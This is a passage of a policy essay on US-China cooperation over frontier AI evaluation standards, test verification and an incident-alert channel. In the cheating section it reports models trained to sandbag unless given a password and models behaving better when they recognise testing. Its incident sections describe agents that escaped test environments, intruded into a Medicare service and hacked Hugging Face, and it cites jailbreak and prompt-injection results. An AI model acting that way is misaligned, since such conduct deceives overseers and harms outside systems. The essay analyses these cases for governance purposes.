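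The best argument for including Chinese companies early is that GenScript helped found the gene synthesis consortium and never left. But the consortium could build on existing lists of pathogens, and its members were small enough to avoid most of the political attention that AI labs receive. An AI standards body open to Chinese companies might well produce something closer to ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves each company to set the difficult thresholds itself.

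Standards bodies can stay open much more easily when their members gain from working the same way. China's Ant Group joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026, the month after American agencies accused Alibaba and others of distillation. The foundation then had 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The best arrangement probably depends on the information being shared. American labs have good reasons to keep jailbreaks that work and methods of detecting distillation within a small group. Those reasons don't apply to thresholds or descriptions of good tests, which any developer would have to read to follow. The Standards Authority could therefore invite Chinese companies to comment on drafts of these from the beginning. American export rules would probably allow this if the Authority, like Appia, intended to publish the results.

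The authority could also make membership depend on a company's conduct and let an independent panel judge applications. One condition might be to stop unauthorised distillation. A Chinese developer would give up a cheap source of training data, so it would want something in return, such as a certificate that customers in Europe and Asia accepted. The panel would struggle to verify compliance if the developer could buy other people's conversations through intermediaries. But the risk of losing that benefit would give the developer a stronger reason to comply than it has now.

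American labs could also take a private text to an open body. Meserole mentions that the US standards committee INCITS is drafting a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. INCITS also organises American participation in ISO's AI committee, so it could propose the text there. Chinese experts could then ask for changes before it became an international standard. The process would take years, and the Americans might have to accept vaguer thresholds to win enough votes. They could keep stricter thresholds among themselves in the meantime.

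## Shared tests and incident reports for AI models

To stop at the same threshold, American and Chinese developers need tests that give the same result in both countries. They also need a way to warn each other when a model has caused trouble. Several groups have written common tests since 2024, but there is no public sign that any developer uses them to decide whether to release a model. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, though they haven't said publicly what counts as an incident.

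### What two laboratories have to agree on

An evaluation standard is a set of instructions for testing a model, detailed enough that two laboratories working separately should get about the same result. Suppose one laboratory in Beijing and another in Washington want to know how well a model can break into computer networks. They have to agree on at least five things:

- *The model.* Developers update their models often and may sell several versions under one name, so both laboratories need the same version. They also have to decide whether to leave its safeguards on.
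- *The tools.* A model that can run code and search the web will solve tasks that it couldn't solve by writing text alone.
- *The effort.* This includes the number of attempts at each task, the computing budget, and how hard the testers work to draw out the model's abilities with better prompts or extra training.
- *The scoring.* The laboratories have to define success and decide whether a partial solution counts. If they use another AI model to grade the answers, both need the same grader with the same instructions.
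- *The disclosure.* Each laboratory has to report the version, tools, effort and scoring rules it used, along with the number of tasks and the margin of error. Otherwise nobody can tell why two results differ.

Which version of a model to test depends on how someone could misuse it. If a developer publishes the weights, testers should remove the safeguards, because users can do the same. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's service, testers should test it with the safeguards on to measure what a customer could do, and again with them off to measure what a thief could do with stolen weights.

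### How effort moves a model across a threshold

Suppose the two countries agree that a model needs stronger safeguards if it solves at least 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. Model A has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt. Model B has a 40 per cent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. With one attempt per task, both should solve about 20 per cent of the tasks.

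Testers could also try each task *n* times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, Model A should solve 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the tasks and Model B ½ × (1 − 0.6ⁿ).

| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 49.7% |

A laboratory that allows three attempts would expect Model A to fall just below the threshold, while one that allows five would call for stronger safeguards, even though both tested the model honestly. Model B stays below 50 per cent on average however often the testers try, which they could not have predicted from its result on one attempt. A good standard would therefore fix the number of attempts and require results at several levels of effort.

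How many attempts a test should allow a model depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, so a test with many attempts is realistic. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus may not know which of ten answers is right, and each mistake could waste weeks, so the model's score on a single attempt may be more informative.

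Chance also affects test scores. On a test with 100 tasks, a model that solves half of such tasks on average could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, so a score of 49 per cent would be a poor reason to release it without the extra safeguards.

### Tests that companies have written together

In 2024 the Chinese companies Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent joined the American companies Google, Meta and Microsoft in developing a security standard for the supply chains of large language models, according to Hale's *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition*. They worked through the World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-profit based in Geneva. The standard addresses risks such as data leaks, model tampering and suppliers that break the rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore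 also helped to draft and review it.

WDTA had published two standards on security testing earlier that year. One, written mainly by Ant Group staff, sorts attacks on a language model by how much the attacker knows about the model. Two laboratories sharing a test need this detail, because a model may resist an attacker who knows little about it but fail against one who has its weights.

The contributors to the supply-chain standard were companies and universities, and neither the Chinese nor the US government has to follow it, although Hale presents it as cooperation between the two countries. A company can also lend engineers to a drafting group without using the standard they help write. WDTA's standards have attracted much less attention since their launch than ISO/IEC 42001, and it is hard to find a developer that reports its test results against them. The companies probably found it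 easier to write a standard on supply-chain security than one that could delay their own releases, because each of them benefits if its suppliers don't leak data.

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI chips, launched AILuminate in December 2024. The test sends a model thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Software counts the unsafe answers, and the model receives one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps the prompts for the official test secret.

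In May 2025 MLCommons and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation released a trial version of AILuminate in Chinese. This took more than translating the prompts, because what people consider hateful or defamatory varies between countries. A Chinese developer also has to satisfy its own regulator about political content, which AILuminate wasn't built to test. A good grade might therefore help the developer win customers in Singapore without helping it register a chatbot in China.

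AILuminate measures how a model answers risky requests, not what it could do without its safeguards. The results are useful to a bank choosing a chatbot, but a developer can't use them to decide when to pause.

### Tests that governments run

Ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China isn't a member.

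The network's members ran the same tests on the same models in separate laboratories and compared the results, as American and Chinese testers would also need to do. One exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin, and another in July 2025 covered AI agents. The members could exchange details freely because none saw the others as a military rival. Even so, they had to work out basics such as how to translate a question and how many attempts to give an agent.

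The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models without China's help. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their tasks.

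CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers, so its results don't reflect any filters DeepSeek applies to its service. That is reasonable for a test of misuse, since a criminal could also avoid the filters by running the weights directly. But CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as evidence of American superiority. A Chinese developer could accept the jailbreak figures and still see the evaluation as promotion for its American competitors.

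Chinese testers can't examine the leading American models as closely as American testers can examine China's open models. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and they keep the weights of their best models secret. An agreement that let each side test the other's models would therefore require more of the American companies, because Chinese developers of open models have already given everyone that access.

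China's industry ministry began building its own AI safety benchmark in July 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the ministry had invited companies and experts to help because it thought existing frameworks didn't meet the country's needs. The centre plans to test for 31 specific risks across six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will give models many automatically generated inputs and have people check the results.

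Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control do not appear in any of the six headings, though some of them may be among the 31 risks. The benchmark may therefore be of little use in determining whether a Chinese model has crossed the thresholds in an American framework. But the centre does plan to test resistance to jailbreaks, as CAISI has done, so jailbreaks are a promising subject for a first shared test. The two sides could check whether their laboratories get the same results on old jailbreaks that most developers have already fixed, which would not give anyone a new way to attack a model.

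### Telecoms security audits and the FCC's laboratory rules

Huawei and its Western competitors already accept the same security audit. The mobile operators' association GSMA runs it as the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). Auditors first examine how a manufacturer designs its products, fixes flaws and issues updates. An accredited laboratory then tests a particular product against security requirements written by 3GPP, the mobile standards consortium.

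Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE all went through the GSMA audit. It made commercial sense, because mobile operators wanted evidence of security and a common scheme saved each manufacturer from answering every operator separately. GSMA appoints the auditing firms, so a manufacturer can't choose a friendly one. The scheme goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, whose auditors check a company's procedures but don't normally test its models.

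NESAS did not stop Western governments from restricting Huawei, since no audit could settle their doubts about its ties to the Chinese state. AI tests have the same limit. Even if a test showed that a Chinese model can't help make a virus, Washington could still keep the model off government computers for fear of espionage. A shared test would still be worth having, as long as nobody expects it to settle every dispute about trust.

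The United States has also become less willing to rely on Chinese testers. Before a phone or Wi-Fi router goes on sale in the US, a laboratory must check that its radio signals meet Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories owned or controlled by the Chinese government or by companies the FCC considers security risks. It estimated that laboratories in China tested about 75 per cent of electronic devices. That September it began withdrawing recognition from seven laboratories.

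Any competent laboratory can repeat a radio measurement, so a false result is fairly easy to expose. If American officials won't rely on a Chinese state laboratory for radio tests, they are unlikely to accept its finding that a model can't build a weapon. The FCC may have worried just as much that Chinese testers would see unreleased American products, but AI developers would have the same worry about their models.

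Having each country test its own models with an agreed method could avoid part of this problem. A laboratory in a third country could repeat some of the tests. Singapore is an obvious candidate, because it belongs to the government network and its institutions have worked on both the WDTA standard and the Chinese version of AILuminate. Its testers would still need access to the models, and the American government might object if the testers had close commercial ties to China.

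### What rivals can safely share

American and Chinese scientists work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of this work are safe to share. It considers four risks: joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal national security secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

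They conclude that two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation: ways of verifying what a developer has done, and shared protocols. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers are riskier, because the testers may have to reveal what their governments know about weapons. Applied to the parts of an evaluation, the same four risks suggest roughly the following division:

| Part of the evaluation | Main risk of sharing it | Who could reasonably see it |
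|---|---|---|
| Definitions, report forms and scoring rules | Very little | Anyone |
| Number of attempts and computing budget | Reveals a little about the developer's resources | Anyone |
| Scores on dangerous tasks | Shows which abilities a rival has | The two governments, with a summary for the public |
| Special methods for drawing out abilities | Could make the rival's models better | The developer and a trusted tester |
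| Secret questions about weapons or hacking | Could help attackers, or let developers train on the test | A trusted tester |

The item in the fourth row of the table is a problem for any evaluation standard, because laboratories can't fully compare results without knowing how hard each one tried to get the best performance from its model. An American lab might have a method that makes its agents much better at long tasks, and that method would be very valuable to a competitor. Instead of disclosing such methods, testers could use a public set of tools and prompts for the shared result and run their best private methods separately. The shared result would underestimate what the model can do, but testers in both countries would have used a similar method.

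Export controls limit the sharing of secret test questions, because an American lab might need a licence to send them to a Chinese company on a US export-control list.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) are more hopeful about sharing test methods. They think tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control could be among the most valuable things for the United States and China to exchange. They also note that frontier safety research has a longer history in the United States than in China, so the Americans might give more than they received.

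Sharing safety methods with a rival can still be in the interest of the country that is ahead. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The Americans gained because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A method for testing whether a model tries to copy itself to another server might be suitable to share for the same reasons, but detailed test questions about making a virus would not be.

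### Checking that a test took place

A test is of little use if a developer can lie about having run it. In November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published a paper on this problem by twelve American, Chinese and other researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how to turn broad safety goals into claims that someone can check, and describes three approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

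A developer might claim that it ran an agreed biology test on the exact model it later released. An inspector could check this by reading the test records and questioning the staff. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights before the test. Any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so an inspector or a cryptographic method would have to confirm that the released model's fingerprint matched the published one. The chips in the data centre could also help if they recorded when a large computing job ran and how much computing it used.

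These approaches cover one another's gaps. A fingerprint can show that someone has replaced a file, which an inspector can't easily see, but it takes an inspector to judge whether the testers asked sensible questions. The chip records would be more useful for detecting an undeclared training run than for judging a test, because a test may need little computing. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more developed than others, and that they need more research and testing before the two countries could agree to use them.

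If arms control is a guide, governments will accept the least intrusive checks first. War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, cites the negotiations over the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests. The treaty left out underground tests because checking for them would have required intrusive inspections. An early AI agreement might likewise cover total computing power, since data centres are easy to find, but not the models themselves.

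However, hostile states have sometimes agreed on measuring instruments as well. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off or supply its own. Similarly, an AI developer could inspect the testing software a foreign laboratory wanted to use, then run it on its own computers. The laboratory would see the scores and some of the answers but never receive the model.

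### Whether tests reveal abilities or invite cheating

The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to keep dangerous test questions and detailed answers secret. The case for keeping the scores secret is weaker. A rival's military could use them to choose which model to steal, but companies already advertise how well their models write code, and anyone can test an open model.

Cheating is harder to deal with. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer could do something similar, because researchers have trained models to fail dangerous tasks unless the user types a password. A developer could also train its model on leaked test questions about refusing harmful requests, or send the testers a more cautious version than the one it sells.

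Even if a developer is honest, its model may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, because advanced models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same standard perfectly and both get misleading results.

Testers can make cheating harder by regularly changing the secret questions, comparing the tested model with the released one, and briefly retraining a copy to see whether hidden abilities appear. They can also compare test results with what the model does after release. If a developer reports that its model can't find software flaws and customers then use it to find hundreds, the test was either poor or dishonest. Some cheating would still go undetected, so a high score for danger is more trustworthy than a low one. A developer has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is, except perhaps to impress investors or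 frighten governments into restricting competitors.

For this reason, it would be unwise to let a developer skip other precautions because its model passed a shared test. The two countries could still agree that any model that fails the test needs stronger safeguards. This modest agreement would give the American and Chinese commitments their first common threshold.

### The US–China incident channel

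A model that passes every test may still cause harm later, so developers and governments also need to report accidents. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks began with the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted that the United States made no matching statement at the time.

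On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving out chips probably helped, because the two sides could discuss accidents without first settling their largest dispute over AI.

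President Trump seemed less enthusiastic than his Treasury Secretary. Just before he met President Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [US Justice Department]!" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement.

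The two governments then published statements confirming the incident channel and another round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their sentences on the channel are almost identical, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The similarity is good evidence that Beijing had accepted the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments would also speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

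In November Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to test models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary didn't mention testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen summit, the two governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what the other side should do after an alert.

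The meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November did little to clarify which tests AI developers should run or which accidents they should report. Trump said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)), which goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons.

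The talks continued even though the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models less than two weeks before the New York meeting and tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It helps that an alert channel requires very little of either government until someone has to use it.

### What the two countries would report

The day after the New York talks, OpenAI recommended shared measures for classifying incidents and common ways to track, report and respond to alignment failures, in which a model pursues something its developer or user didn't intend. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that OpenAI wants these standards to cover accidents both in testing and in the real world. The company wants AI safety institutes around the world to develop the standards through CAISI. China isn't a member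 of the institutes' network, so it would probably want another way to take part.

Tests of AI models can already affect real systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reported that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Although OpenAI was running a test, the Australian government experienced an intrusion. A sensible classification would depend on whom the accident affected, regardless of what the developer was doing at the time.

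In July about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. If the agents had hacked a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials there might have suspected an American cyberattack. An early call from Washington explaining that a company had lost control of its agents could have prevented retaliation, if Beijing believed it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack common criteria for such a notice and that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

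Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the countries would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. He thinks they can set these up without trusting each other first, because both know they are vulnerable. But a phone line only helps if someone answers it, and US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

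The planned channel also has no place for companies, as Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies noted. A developer will usually learn of an accident before its government does. If a Chinese lab lost control of an agent attacking American hospitals, the lab would have to tell a ministry, which would then decide whether to tell Washington. The hospitals might hear about it a day later. The governments could agree in advance to let developers report a few kinds of emergency to both of them at once, such as a still-spreading agent that its developer can't stop.

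Most accidents are less urgent but could still teach other developers something. When MiniMax's M4 model escaped from its test environment and attacked the company's own systems, it probably posed no threat to American national security, but every lab that tests similar agents would benefit from knowing how it got out. Nuclear operators already circulate such reports through WANO. An AI version could leave out the developer's name and describe only the type of model, the failed safeguard and the repair.

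Companies and governments have reasons to keep quiet about AI incidents. A report can attract regulators and lawsuits, and it may help a rival's hackers exploit a flaw before the developer fixes it. Setting a short deadline for a basic warning and leaving the fuller account until after the repair would reduce the second problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting at the UN Security Council in September. At the same meeting, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted countries to begin with limited agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build a global alert system and ways to verify the agreements.

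Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make the channel more useful by publishing a short list of incidents that always require a call and naming who will answer.
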